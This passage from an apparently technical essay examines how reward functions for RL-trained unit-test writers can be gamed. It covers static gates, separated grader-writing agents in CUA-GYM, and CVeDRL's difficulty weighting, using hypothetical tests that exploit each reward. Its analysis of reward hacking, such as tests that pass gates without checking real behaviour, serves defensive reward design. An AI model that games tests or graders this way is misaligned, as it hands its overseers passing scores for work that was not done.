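They also trained some models on one property and then on another. Of the 12 measures targeted in the second stage, 6 improved or stayed about the same and 6 got worse. Assertions improved in all three models trained on them second, while focal calls fell in all three models trained on those second. The highest assertion rate in any of these experiments, 98.1%, came from a model trained first on focal calls and then on avoiding duplicates, with no reward for including assertions.

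These results show that adding static rewards together can affect the properties themselves unpredictably. The experiment had no execution reward and no version in which one quality property gated another, so it can't show whether a sum is easier to game than a gate.

### Gates on tests and graders

One published test writer does put static checks in front of an execution reward. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tomhu, in *RL4TG Qwen3 8B Direct GRPO*, describes a model trained on 1,582 Java examples from Defects4J. An invalid test earns −1, and a valid one earns

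0.4 × line coverage + 0.6 × branch coverage + mutation score.

A test receives the coverage part of the reward only if it calls the focal method, contains an assertion, and passes a check on "local focal-data provenance". The model card doesn't define this last check, which presumably requires the asserted value to come from the focal method.

For `shipping`, this reward would give A 0 points, B and C 1, D 1.6 and E 2. If the provenance check works as its name suggests, F would lose its coverage points because it asserts something about the source text. It would keep 1 point for its mutation score, the same total as B and less than D. That is better than letting F tie with E, but a gate on the whole reward would remove that point too.

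The gate could also recreate the problem with G. If D's assertions were in a helper method and the checks missed them, D would earn only the 0.6 from its mutation score, while B would still earn 1. The mutation score is noisy too, since the trainer samples at most three mutants per test. If it drew three of the five `shipping` mutants at random, D would have a one in ten chance of killing all three and tying with E.

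The card includes no results and no comparison with an ungated version, so it shows that someone has built such a gate but not whether it helps. A second card, tomhu's *RL4TG DeepSeek Coder 1.3B GRPO*, also includes no results.

A trainer can also apply a gate before training begins. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that operate a computer. Each task needs a grader, a program that inspects the computer afterwards and scores the agent's work. One LLM agent sets up the computer as it should look before and after the task. Another writes the grader from the task description and these two states, without seeing the first agent's scripts. The two LLM agents revise their work until the grader distinguishes the unfinished state from the finished one.

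A grader with no real checks, like test A, would give both states the same score and fail. Separating the agents addresses a problem closer to the one in test F. Wang and colleagues say that when a single agent does both jobs, the grader tends to re-check how the finished state was built instead of whether the task is done. For unit tests, the equivalent would be to hide the implementation and give the test writer only a specification, as UTRL does.

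The graders then go through an LLM vote, with hacking risk as one criterion, and a trial in which another model attempts the task. Since the filter runs before training, the policy can't adapt the graders to get past it. But a test writer's output changes throughout training, so its gate has to keep working on tests that the policy has learned to write because they pass the gate.

### A static measure the policy can't change

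All the static checks so far measure the test, which the policy controls. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, measure the code under test instead. They calculate a difficulty D from 0 to 1, using the variety of operators and operands in the code and a standard index of how hard it is to maintain. Once a test is in the right format, the main part of its reward is

- −2 if it crashes;
- −2 + D if it runs but an assertion fails;
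- coverage score × (1 + D) if it passes.

The coverage score rises steeply near full coverage, to encourage the model to reach rare branches.

The policy can't raise D by adding comments to its test or deleting loops from it. But D is the same for good and bad tests of the same function. All six `shipping` tests pass with full coverage, so they earn the same reward.

Shi and colleagues wanted D to make the model work harder on difficult code. But GRPO compares tests of the same function, and the gap between a passing test with full coverage and a failing one is 3 points whatever D is. D does widen the gap between a wrong assertion and a crash on difficult code, and it changes how partial coverage compares with the other outcomes.

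Adding D to a reward with the format check raised the share of tests that passed from 69.5% to 80.0% on MBPP+ and from 68.1% to 84.1% on HumanEval+. The version without D had a fixed penalty of −1.5 for a failed assertion, so the gap there was 2.5 points instead of 3. Some of the improvement may come from that change, and testing a version with the same D for every function would help separate the two effects.

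The reward still encourages cautious tests. On HumanEval+, the trained model wrote 2.41 assertions per test class, compared with 4.38 for the untrained Qwen3-0.6B, and Shi and colleagues think this is because every extra assertion is another chance to fail. But using the trained model's tests to choose among programs written by Llama3-8B led to a correct choice 72.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the untrained model's tests. Even so, the researchers list a weak ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones as a limitation, and suggest adding mutants in future work.
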